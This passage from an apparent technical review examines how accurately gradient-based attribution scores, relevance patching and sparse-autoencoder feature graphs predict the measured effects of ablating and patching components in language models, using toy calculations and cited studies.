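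An ablation can also seem to have little effect because another component compensates for it. In the task with John and Mary, some attention heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablate one of them, a backup head that is normally inactive starts copying the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so an ablation would show only about 30 per cent of it.

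Suppose we add a backup node b to the example, so that d = ReLU(u + b − 1), where b is 0 while u is above 2.5 and 0.7 otherwise. Lowering u from 3 to 2 changes d by −1 if b is held at 0 (the direct effect), but by only −0.3 if b responds (the total effect). The gradient at u = 3 predicts −1 because b is flat there, so it matches the direct effect but is more than three times the total effect. Both measurements are correct, since d did depend on u on this prompt, and b would have made up for most of the drop in u.

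Patching can produce the opposite error and make an unused part of the model look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third unit copies the input to the output. The first varies with the input but can't affect the output, and the second is always zero, though it would affect the output if it changed. Suppose x is 1 and we patch from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to have transferred the input, but the third unit still holds 1. The output changed because the difference in the first unit pushed the second to a value it never normally takes.

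Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2-small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. They optimized a direction in the eighth-layer MLP so that patching along it would make the model favour the wrong name. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7 per cent on average. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix discards, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent, even though that part has no effect by itself. Patching the whole MLP activation increased the difference by 8 per cent.

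In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks distribute information. They apply the same test to the third hidden unit, which everyone agrees does the copying. After they remove the part that can't reach the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct explanation would fail the test too.

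This calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as is usual when patching along a direction, gives the full 5. But it also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The test can't distinguish the two with or without rescaling, which supports Wu and colleagues on the toy example.

They also object that the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts half the log-odds is important even if it rarely changes the answer. For feature graphs, the log-odds are the better measure, since few edges could flip an answer alone. The result for the whole MLP is also hard to dismiss. Replacing the activation with a real one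 from the other prompt did not shift the log-odds towards the wrong name, so the direction's effect depended on mixing values from two prompts.

SAE features should be less prone to this problem than a direction chosen for its effect, because training selects them for reconstructing activations. However, ranking thousands of features by their effects brings back some selection for effect. The cancelling features in Delisle and Tan's SAEs also resemble the MLP direction, because an effect appears only when the researcher changes one part without the other. Patching the whole activation at the same point is a useful check. If that has no effect but patching a single feature has a large one, the feature may matter only in a state the model doesn't normally enter.

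### Matching the intervention to the question

Zero ablation is suited to finding out what would happen if a feature were suppressed. The ablation should keep the SAE error and let every later node respond before the output is measured. The measured effect then includes any compensation by backup components, so a small total effect doesn't show that the feature played no part in the original pass.

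A contrasting prompt is better for explaining why a model chose "are" over "is", because it changes the noun's number and little else. Patching in both directions helps reveal features that substitute for each other or work only together. Mean ablation is more useful for removing many nodes at once. Marks and colleagues use it as a baseline that keeps what the prompts have in common but removes what distinguishes them.

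Testing an edge requires path patching that sets u to the same new value used to compute the score and holds the intermediate nodes and errors at their clean values. The effect should be measured at d or m, whichever the score predicts will change. Moving u only part of the way to its new value can then show how far the linear estimate holds.

Udell's scores predict the effects of zero ablations once their sign is reversed. Comparing them with the effect of a patch from another prompt also requires rescaling them in proportion to the change in activation. If the predicted effect of taking u from 3 to 0 is −3, the predicted effect of taking it from 3 to 2 is −1.

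## Comparing edge scores with measured effects

Once a researcher has settled on an intervention, the basic test of edge accuracy is simple. It consists of picking a sample of edges, carrying out the path patch for each one, and plotting the measured effects against the scores. Perfect scores would put every point on the line where the two are equal. Suppose five edges give these results:

| Edge | Score | Measured effect |
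|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | −2 | −1 |
| D | 1 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 3 |

The scores of A, B and C are exactly twice their measured effects. For those three alone, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5, and the correlation is 1 because correlation ignores a constant factor. D's score has the wrong sign. E has the largest effect of the five, but a graph would leave it out. Adding D and E lowers the correlation to 0.44 and the slope to 0.35. Neither figure shows what went wrong, so sign errors and missed edges are worth counting separately.

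Testing only the edges that passed the threshold will miss any edge like E. A purely random sample may contain few edges that matter, since most candidate edges have almost no effect. Testing the highest-scoring edges along with a random sample of the rest checks for both kinds of error. All the edges on one prompt share the clean run, so path patching 200 of them takes about 400 further passes.

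### Edges between model components

Syed and colleagues made this comparison on a four-layer, attention-only transformer that completes Python docstrings. The edges connect whole components, such as attention heads, instead of SAE features. The scores accounted for only 27 per cent of the variance in the measured effects, and the fitted slope was 0.531. Syed and colleagues took the slope to mean that attribution patching overestimates effects by a factor of about two.

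That interpretation would fit edges A, B and C, but not a correlation this weak. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation times the spread of the measured effects, divided by the spread of the scores. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the two spreads were nearly equal. If every score had been double the true effect, the scores would have had twice the spread of the effects. More likely, some scores were much too high and others too low. Edges with large scores would still tend to have effects smaller than their scores, and these are the edges that end up in a graph.

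Syed and colleagues examined one edge with an especially large score. Replacing its activation with the corrupted value slightly increased the logit difference, but attribution patching had predicted a much larger increase. The logit difference followed a downward-bending curve between the clean and corrupted values, so a straight line drawn from the clean end overestimated the increase. The curves for the other outliers they examined had the same shape, and all of these edges started at the token or position embeddings. Syed and colleagues suggest that the model never normally receives a blend of two embeddings as input.

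Despite these errors, the scores were good at finding circuits. Syed and colleagues compared the highest-scoring edges with circuits that researchers had found for three tasks. They did the same for Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a slower method that patches edges individually and prunes those with little effect. The gradient scores recovered the known circuit better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks. In the task with John and Mary, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

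Finding a circuit only requires the important edges to rank above the unimportant ones. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and an error in a single score matters only if it moves the edge across the cut-off. The signs of the scores in the John and Mary task also made sense. Edges from heads that copy the right name mostly had negative scores, meaning that corrupting those edges would lower the logit difference, while edges from heads that lower the right name's logit mostly had positive scores.

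This success is weaker evidence that the numbers on a graph's edges are accurate. Readers will assume that an edge labelled 3 is three times as strong an influence as one labelled 1, and a good ranking doesn't support that. The human circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, because the people who drew them may have missed edges. Using the gradient method to select edges and then running ACDC on them recovered the docstring circuit better than the gradient method alone, so real patching was still useful after the gradient scores had narrowed the set of candidate edges.

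### SAE features and errors

Marks and colleagues checked their estimates on 30 prompts that require agreement across a relative clause. They patched features and SAE errors at individual token positions to compute their exact indirect effects on m, then compared these with the estimates from attribution patching and integrated gradients. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. These underestimates led them to adopt integrated gradients, which gave estimates much closer to the exact values in those layers.

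This check on nodes compared the estimated total effect of a feature on m with the true total effect. It did not test edges, because it did not measure how much one feature influences another.

Accurate node scores don't guarantee accurate edge scores. To first order, a node's effect is the sum of the effects along its outgoing edges, so errors in the edge scores can cancel. If a feature has two outgoing edges with true effects of 3 and 2, but their scores are 5 and 0, the total is still correct. Errors can also compound, because an edge score is the product of two slopes. If each slope is 20 per cent too high, the edge score is 44 per cent too high. Integrated gradients doesn't reduce these errors, because the edge formula doesn't use it.

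### Where the errors come from

For a smooth measure m, the effect of changing a value from a to a′ is

m(a′) − m(a) = m′(a) × (a′ − a) + ½ × m″(a) × (a′ − a)² + …

where m′ is the slope and m″ is the curvature. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest, so for modest changes the error grows with the square of the change. Let m = 4a − a². Raising a from 0 to 1 changes m by 3, while the slope at 0 predicts 4. Raising a to 0.5 changes m by 1.75, against a prediction of 2. Half the change produces a quarter of the error. The curvature here is negative, as it was for the outlying edges in the docstring model, and the estimate is too high for the same reason.

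A ReLU has no curvature except at its kink, where the slope jumps. Suppose

d = ReLU(1.5u − 1)

m = 3d

If u is 2, then d is 2 and m is 6. The slope of m with respect to u is 4.5, so the gradient predicts that zeroing u will change m by −9. But d reaches zero when u falls to 2/3, and lowering u further doesn't change m, so the true change is −6. Ten-step integrated gradients averages the slope at u = 0, 0.2, …, 1.8. Six of those points lie above 2/3, so the average slope is 2.7 and the estimate is −5.4.

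Patching in the other direction causes a worse failure. If u is 0 on the clean prompt and 2 on the patch prompt, d starts inactive, so the slope is zero.

| Change in u | Measured change in m | Gradient | Ten-step integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | −6 | −9 | −5.4 |
| 0 to 2 | +6 | 0 | +6.3 |

The same connection therefore looks too strong in a graph that explains an active feature by ablation, and it is missing from a graph meant to show what would have activated the feature. Saturation, where a response has levelled off, reverses the pattern. In the earlier example, with m = 4 × min(1, a) and a at 3, the gradient is zero and so misses the effect of ablation.

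The output measure itself can have a gradient of zero on the clean run, which would give every edge a score of 0. This happens with the KL divergence, which some researchers use to measure how far a patch moves the model's output probabilities from the original ones. It is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the clean run is at its minimum, where every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues used measures specific to each task, such as the logit difference, to avoid this.

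Attention has a saturation problem of its own. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions. Each position has an attention score, which comes from comparing a vector called a query with a vector called a key, and the softmax converts these scores into weights. If s is the difference between the two scores, the weight on the first position is

1 / (1 + e^(−s))

At s = 5 the weight is 0.993, and its slope with respect to s is 0.0066. Patching s to 0 lowers the weight to 0.5, a change of −0.493. The gradient predicts a change of −0.033, about a fifteenth of that. Features that influence where a head attends can therefore receive scores that are far too low. This is less of a problem for features that influence what the head copies, because that part of the calculation is linear when the weights are fixed.

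Small errors matter more when a node's effects partly cancel. Suppose a node raises m by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, it gives −9.9, and the estimated total is 0.1, ten times too small. Separate edges for the two routes would avoid the problem in principle, but nodes are selected before edges. A node with a score of 0.1 may fall below the threshold, and the graph then has neither edge.

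Layer normalization also distorts the estimates. Ignoring some details, it divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Replacing the vector with (5, 0) gives (1, 0), so the first coordinate rises by 0.4, but the gradient estimate is 0.64. Holding the length fixed at 5 gives an estimate of 2/5 = 0.4, which is exact because both vectors have the same length. Nanda recommends this correction for patching large parts of a model. Kramár and colleagues justify it by noting that the clean and patched activations usually have similar sizes even when they point in different directions.

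That reason applies less well to ablating a single feature, which can change the vector's length. Replacing (3, 4) with (0, 4) shortens the vector, which raises the second normalized coordinate from 0.8 to 1, an increase of 0.2. If the length is held fixed, the estimated increase is zero. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 0.29, which is too high but has the right sign.

### Recomputing attention and dropping layers

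Kramár and colleagues designed AtP*, a variant of attribution patching, to handle saturated attention and cancellation. When a patch changes a query, AtP* combines the new query with the clean keys and recomputes the attention weights exactly. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the output measure with respect to the weights. In the two-position example, AtP* would use the true change of −0.493 instead of −0.033. A similar step handles keys, and correcting every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes. AtP* still uses a linear estimate for everything after the attention weights.

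To handle cancellation, AtP* uses GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. If a direct and an indirect effect nearly cancel, blocking the gradient through the layer that carries the indirect effect exposes the direct one. The node's score is the sum of the absolute values of these estimates, divided by one less than the number of layers.

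Suppose the node with a direct effect of 10 and an estimated indirect effect of −9.9 is in a 12-layer model. Dropping the node's own layer gives 0, dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect gives 10, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.1. The total is 11, and dividing by one less than the number of layers, also 11, gives a score of 1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, since a 24-layer model would give 0.53. But both scores are well above the original 0.1, so the node is less likely to fall below the threshold. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so a graph that distinguishes positive from negative influences would need another source for the signs.

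Kramár and colleagues tested these corrections on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, they asked for the country Barcelona is in and replaced activations with those from a prompt about Beijing. Recomputing the attention weights produced most of the improvement for attention nodes, because many of the nodes that ordinary attribution patching had missed were queries and keys in saturated heads. GradDrop recovered several neurons with large effects. To check that cancellation had caused the misses, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0 for the three neurons they highlighted, compared with a median of 0.77 among nodes with a direct effect. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

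Averaging over many prompt pairs reduced the benefit of GradDrop, because effects that cancel on one prompt may not cancel on another. Cancellation is therefore a greater risk for a graph of a single forward pass than for a graph that summarizes a dataset.

The main test counted the forward passes needed to find the most important nodes by computing the scores and then patching nodes in descending order of score. Ordinary attribution patching did better than the alternatives that Kramár and colleagues tried, including patching random groups of nodes, and AtP* did better still. In this procedure a false positive adds only one extra pass, because patching exposes it. Kramár and colleagues therefore didn't examine how common false positives were or how closely the scores matched the sizes of the effects. Their results support using gradients to choose which nodes to patch, but provide little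 support for printing the scores on a graph without patching anything. AtP* can be extended to edges, but the measurements concern nodes.

They also describe a way to estimate what the scores miss. After setting aside the highest-scoring nodes, a researcher patches random subsets of the rest and compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given node with that of subsets that don't. A statistical test on the difference gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect among the low-scoring nodes. Counting missed edges in a random sample can't provide such a limit, since a sample of 200 could easily omit the only important edge. The method assumes that the effects of patched nodes roughly add up, but this assumption fails for features that substitute for each other.

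### Replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which changes the backward pass. The method still multiplies the change in a value by a coefficient, but it computes the coefficient with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Linear layers keep their ordinary gradients. For layer normalization, the method treats the divisor as a constant, as in the calculation with (3, 4) and (5, 0).

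The rule for activation functions makes the largest difference. Many transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. Relevance patching holds that factor constant, so the coefficient is Φ(x) instead of the slope. At x = −0.75, the output is −0.17 and the slope is almost zero, so the gradient estimate for setting x to 0 is also almost zero. Relevance patching multiplies the factor, 0.227, by the change of 0.75 to get 0.17, which is the true effect. Its estimate is always exact for setting x to zero, because it follows the straight line between the current point and the origin. For patching x to 1, it gives 0.40, which is closer to the true change of 1.01 than the gradient estimate but still less than half of it.

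Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and relevance patching with actual patching on 100 prompt pairs of the John and Mary type in eight models. The table shows how well each method's scores correlate with the measured effects in five of those models. The value for attribution patching comes before the arrow, and the value for relevance patching comes after it.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
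|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, attribution patching was nearly useless and relevance patching was highly accurate. The improvement was smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models, where neither method exceeded 0.63. For attention outputs, relevance patching improved little on attribution patching in most models, partly because attribution patching had already done well. In GPT-2 small, attribution patching was slightly better. Jafari and colleagues did not apply a special rule to attention in these experiments, so saturated attention weights could still cause errors.

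These correlations are for whole component outputs, which are much larger than SAE features, and they don't measure slope. Scores that were all twice the true effect would still correlate perfectly with it. The GELU rule also doesn't improve on the gradient for a ReLU. A ReLU multiplies its input by 1 above zero and by 0 below zero, so holding that factor constant gives the ordinary gradient. Relevance patching would therefore still predict −9 and 0 in the example with u and d. Many SAEs apply a ReLU to every feature, and relevance patching leaves that part of an edge uncorrected.

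Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to select nodes for circuits in Pythia-70M, using the SAEs that Marks and colleagues had trained. The circuits retained about as much of the model's behaviour as those found by ten-step integrated gradients, and the method took about as much computation as ordinary attribution patching. The experiment evaluated the selected nodes as a group, so its result is consistent with large errors in individual edges.

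Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that relevance patching and a version of integrated gradients often disagree, though both improve on the gradient. They scored attention heads and MLP blocks in five models on six tasks, and the rank correlation between the two methods on the same example averaged only 0.36. Some of this disagreement could come from unimportant components, whose order is close to arbitrary, but the methods also disagreed about which components belong near the top. The circuits they selected for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit. For circuits of equal size, that means sharing about 37 per cent of their components. If both methods are supposed to estimate the effect of the same patch, at least one of them is ranking important components badly, but comparing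 the rankings doesn't show which one.

### Attribution methods that agree with each other

Agreement wouldn't have settled the question either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares SHAP with integrated gradients and with a single gradient multiplied by the feature's distance from its average value, using the features of an SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2-small. SHAP divides a prediction among features by averaging what each one contributes in combination with different sets of the others.

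The attributions in this study explain probes, small classifiers that read the SAE features and predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured causal effects by changing features inside GPT-2-small and recording the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful". A mismatch between the attributions and these effects could mean that the attribution method was wrong about the probe, or that the probe relied on features that the language model doesn't use in the same way. The study has no edges between features, so it bears only indirectly on feature graphs.

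With a one-hidden-layer probe, the three methods ranked 116 features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between them. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were between −0.16 and −0.03, none statistically distinguishable from zero. Attribution methods can make the same errors, so checking a gradient-based graph against integrated gradients or SHAP provides little evidence of its accuracy, even if they agree. For a linear probe, the three methods are mathematically identical, so they would agree perfectly even if the probe were unrelated to the model's behaviour.

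Scores for individual sentences predicted direction better than scores averaged over many sentences. Among active features, the sentence-level SHAP scores had correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 with the two probes, while the averaged scores had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44. This favours computing a graph from the prompt it is supposed to explain, although the sentence-level correlations are still very weak.

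Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. In 100 cases they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, and in another 100 they deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment. They then measured how often a feature whose activation had changed received a higher score than one whose activation had not, with 50 per cent expected by chance. SHAP scored the changed feature higher 79.2 per cent of the time for insertions and 52.0 per cent for deletions.

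The deletions did affect the language model, moving the logit difference in the expected direction in 77 per cent of cases. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so that no single one stands out. The methods themselves may also contribute, because a feature for the deleted word is inactive in the edited sentence. Most SAE features are inactive most of the time, so the feature's value is then close to its average. Attributions based on the distance from that average will be close to zero, however much the feature mattered before the edit. Patching from the original sentence would restore the feature and measure its effect.

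## When an ablation changes which features are active

The estimation errors described so far come from nonlinearities in the model's own computation. Edges that end at an SAE feature have another source of error. An SAE activates only a few of its features at each position, and an ablation earlier in the model can change which ones. A gradient computed before the ablation doesn't account for this change.

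### Three selection rules

An SAE's encoder first computes a score for every feature, w · (x − b) + c in the earlier formula. A selection rule then turns the scores into coefficients. ReLU keeps every positive score and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU keeps a score only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. TopK keeps the k largest positive scores, so whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' scores.

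*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains why ReLU can be too restrictive. A ReLU feature's threshold is also the point from which the SAE measures its coefficient, so raising the threshold to exclude weak, spurious activations also shrinks the strong ones. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes how JumpReLU and TopK avoid this by separating whether a feature is active from the size of its coefficient.

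That separation lets the coefficient jump. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, raising the score from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the coefficient from 0 to 0.51. With ReLU, the same rise changes the coefficient by at most 0.02. Under all three rules, the slope of a coefficient with respect to its own score is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it is not, so the gradient does not account for the jump.

Consider a TopK SAE with k = 1 and two features, whose scores are 1.00 and 0.95. Only the first is active, so the coefficients are (1.00, 0). Suppose ablating a feature in the previous layer lowers the first score to 0.90 and leaves the second at 0.95. The second feature now has the higher score, so the coefficients become (0, 0.95). The gradient correctly predicts the 0.10 drop in the first score but keeps the second coefficient at zero, so the predicted coefficients are (0.90, 0).

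Li measures such mistakes by dividing the length of the error by the length of the true change. Here the prediction misses by (0.90, −0.95), and the true change is (−1.00, 0.95):

relative error = √(0.90² + 0.95²) / √(1.00² + 0.95²) ≈ 0.95

Predicting no change would have an error of 1. With ReLU, both features would be active before and after the ablation, and the gradient's prediction would be exact.

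### How often the active set changes

Most evidence on how common such switches are comes from Li's single-author preprint, which covers small models. Each test uses two SAEs on the residual stream, one layer apart. Five public pairs use TopK: three on Pythia-70M, one on a version of that model trained on deduplicated text, and one on Pythia-160M. A sixth public pair uses ReLU. Li also trained eight TopK pairs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Six started from different random weights, and the other two started from the same weights but were trained on the data in different orders.

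At 512 positions in held-out text, Li scaled the coefficient of every active feature in the earlier layer to 0, 50 and 90 per cent of its value, then reran the transformer block between the two layers to get the exact coefficients in the later layer. Li measured the effects at the later features rather than at the output, so the errors concern the last two factors in Marks and colleagues' edge formula, ∂d/∂u × (u′ − u).

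Zeroing one feature changed the next layer's active set in 74 to 89 per cent of cases on the public TopK pairs, and in 92 per cent on Li's own. On the public pairs, the features that entered or left the active set accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in coefficients. The coefficient of such a feature typically moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as its score. In the example, the first feature's score falls by 0.10 and its coefficient by 1.00, a factor of 10.

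On the ReLU pair, some feature crossed zero in 69 per cent of ablations, but the features that crossed accounted for only 5 per cent of the change. These SAEs differ from the TopK ones in training data budget and software as well as in selection rule. Still, one would expect a small contribution, because a ReLU coefficient has to be small just before it reaches zero. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M use ReLU, which should largely protect their graphs from this problem. Li measured no JumpReLU SAEs. The TopK figures may not carry over to them, because JumpReLU coefficients also jump but one feature's entry doesn't push another out.

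Features near the cutoff are unstable even without an ablation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which features of a GPT-2 TopK SAE stayed active. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1 per cent dropped out, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it. Increasing k from 32 to 128 improved the SAE's reconstructions but crowded more features around the cutoff, and the chance that a rare feature survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent. Paraphrasing a prompt could therefore add or remove nodes in a graph.

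### Selecting again after the prediction

The usual method, which Li calls the standard graph, adds the changes predicted by the gradients only to features that were already active. Li's remedy, the "margin graph", uses the same gradients but adds the predicted changes to every feature's score and then applies the selection rule again. In the example, the predicted scores are 0.90 and 0.95, so the margin graph selects the second feature and gives the correct coefficients, (0, 0.95).

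A feature's margin is how far its score must move, with the other scores fixed, before the feature enters or leaves the active set. Both features in the example have margins of magnitude 0.05. Predicting which features will enter requires both the margin and the predicted change in score. On the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, Li tested several methods of selecting the entering features, giving each the number that would enter. Selecting the features closest to the cutoff was right 43 per cent of the time, and selecting those with the largest predicted rise was right 3 per cent of the time. Ranking features by their predicted scores, which combines the margin and the predicted change, was right 85 per cent of the time.

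The table gives the median relative error for each graph, with the standard graph before the arrow and the margin graph after it.

| SAE pair | Feature set to zero | Feature halved | Feature reduced by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 → 0.121 | 0.702 → 0.042 | 0.017 → 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 → 0.073 | 0.612 → 0.036 | 0.013 → 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 4 and 5 | 0.784 → 0.106 | 0.780 → 0.036 | 0.020 → 0.010 |
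| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 → 0.032 | 0.759 → 0.016 | 0.007 → 0.005 |
| Deduplicated Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.794 → 0.128 | 0.781 → 0.039 | 0.018 → 0.010 |
| Deduplicated Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.075 → 0.022 | 0.027 → 0.011 | 0.003 → 0.002 |
| Li's own SAEs | 0.842 → 0.050 | 0.866 → 0.020 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

For zero ablations on the TopK pairs, the standard graph was only modestly better than predicting no change. Halving a feature instead of zeroing it hardly improved the graph's predictions, and on the first pair it still changed the active set in 65 per cent of cases. Reducing a feature by a tenth did so in only 22 per cent, and the standard graph's median error fell to 0.017. But the median can be low even if errors are large in a fifth of cases, so this figure doesn't show that the graph was accurate when the active set did change.

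Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the block between the two layers is affine along the intervention, meaning that removing half of the feature changes the next activation exactly half as much as removing all of it. The gradient then predicts the new activation exactly. The encoder's scores are a linear function of that activation plus a constant, so they are also exact, and applying the selection rule to them gives the exact coefficients. Any error in the margin graph therefore comes from curvature in the block.

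The standard graph can be badly wrong even for an affine block. If entering features account for a fraction s of the squared change in the coefficients, the graph's relative error can't be below √s. In the example, the second feature's share is 0.95² / (1.00² + 0.95²), or 47 per cent, so the error must be at least 0.69. The actual error is higher, at 0.95, because the graph also fails to predict that the first feature will leave.

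A more accurate gradient doesn't solve the problem. On the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, recomputing the attention weights exactly, as Kramár and colleagues do, lowered the standard graph's error for zero ablations only from 0.739 to 0.731. Selecting the active features again from the improved scores lowered the error to 0.072. Comparing the predicted scores with the old cutoff doesn't work well either, because the ablation can change the cutoff. In the example, the old cutoff is 1.00, and neither 0.90 nor 0.95 reaches it. Across all three intervention strengths, using the old cutoff gave a median error of 0.516, compared with 0.564 for the standard graph and 0.033 for the margin graph.

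Li also devised a check for which predictions to trust. It estimates the block's curvature, calculates how wrong each predicted score could be, and accepts a feature's predicted state only if the score is further from the cutoff than that possible error. None of the 668 million states it accepted was wrong, but most were for features that were far below the cutoff and stayed inactive. For single-feature zero ablations, the check accepted only about 6 to 29 per cent of the features predicted to be active. It also samples the curvature at just three points, so it can't guarantee that an accepted state is correct.

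### Why better coefficients predicted the output worse

Li then tested whether the margin graph's coefficients also better predict what the model will do. The test used 200 prompts such as "The author near the cabinets", where the verb should agree with the first noun. Li changed each active feature in layer 3 at the last position and recorded the effect on the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verbs. In a second run, without that intervention, Li wrote a graph's predicted coefficients into layer 4, kept the SAE error there at its original value, and let the rest of the model run. The table gives the mean difference between the two effects for the 4,893 interventions with an effect of at least 0.034.

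| Coefficients written into layer 4 | Mean error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus randomly chosen entering features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact coefficients | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error was nearly twice the standard graph's, and larger than the error from predicting no change. Using the exact coefficients gave almost as large an error, so inaccurate coefficients can't be the main reason. Both did badly because the test held the SAE error fixed, although it changes along with the coefficients.

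This happens in the earlier example, where the activation is (1.00, 0.95) and each feature's direction is one of the two axes. Each feature's score is therefore the activation's coordinate on its axis. With k = 1, the SAE represents the first coordinate and leaves the second in the error.

| | Features | SAE error | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ablation | (1.00, 0) | (0, 0.95) | (1.00, 0.95) |
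| After the ablation | (0, 0.95) | (0.90, 0) | (0.90, 0.95) |
| Margin graph, original error | (0, 0.95) | (0, 0.95) | (0, 1.90) |
| Standard graph, original error | (0.90, 0) | (0, 0.95) | (0.90, 0.95) |

The ablation moves the activation by only 0.10, because an almost opposite change in the error cancels most of the 1.38 change in the feature part. Combining the correct new features with the old error counts the second coordinate twice and loses the first. The standard graph still gets the activation right, although its features are wrong.

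The effect is smaller in real SAEs. On the public TopK pairs, the change from features entering or leaving the active set was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the activation itself, compared with 0.045 times on the ReLU pair. When Li inserted the exact coefficients together with the updated error, they reproduced the intervention's effect on the output, which is guaranteed.

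A switch between features is therefore mostly a change in how the SAE describes the activation. It may correspond to very little change in the model, because later layers receive the whole activation. Predicting which features an ablation will turn on requires selecting the SAE's active features again, but doing so makes predictions of the output less accurate unless the SAE error is also updated. The standard graph was also inaccurate in this test, with a mean error of 62 per cent of the mean effect.

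This result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs. Li had planned a second task, continuing a repeated sequence of words, but Pythia-70M preferred the right word on only 44 per cent of trial prompts, below the 70 per cent threshold Li had set in advance. The ordering might differ for other behaviours, but the doubled coordinate in the example would be a problem for any of them.

### Ablating several features and crossing several layers

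Removing several features at once takes the model further from the point where the gradient was measured. On Li's own SAEs, the margin graph's median error rose from 0.287 for two features to 0.458 for 16, while the standard graph's fell from 0.770 to 0.551. On the public pair of Pythia-70M SAEs at layers 3 and 4, 16 features are the whole active set, and when all were removed the margin graph did worse than the standard graph, with an error of 0.670 against 0.631. Integrated gradients, measured at five points and followed by a new selection of active features, had much lower errors of 0.124 on the public pair and 0.0043 on Li's SAEs.

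Predicting effects along a path through the graph is even harder. Suppose a feature in layer 3 affects features in layer 4, which in turn affect features in layer 5. One way to predict the effect on the layer 5 features is to calculate the change in the layer 4 coefficients, use the features' directions to convert it back into a change in the activation, and pass that change through the next block. Li compared this method with carrying the predicted activation change through both blocks and using the SAE only at the end.

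| What passes through layer 4 | Median error at layer 5 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient change from the standard graph | 0.884 |
| Coefficient change from the margin graph | 0.999 |
| Exact coefficient change | 0.996 |
| Activation change predicted by the gradient | 0.053 |
| Exact activation change | 0.029 |

Even knowing the middle features exactly was nearly useless, because converting their coefficients back into an activation leaves out the change in the SAE error. In the example, the next block would receive a change of (−1.00, 0.95), but the real change is (−0.10, 0). Marks and colleagues include SAE errors as nodes, so their graphs can represent influence that passes through the error. But a reader who follows only the labelled features from layer to layer, skipping the unlabelled error nodes, would leave out that influence, much as these chains do.

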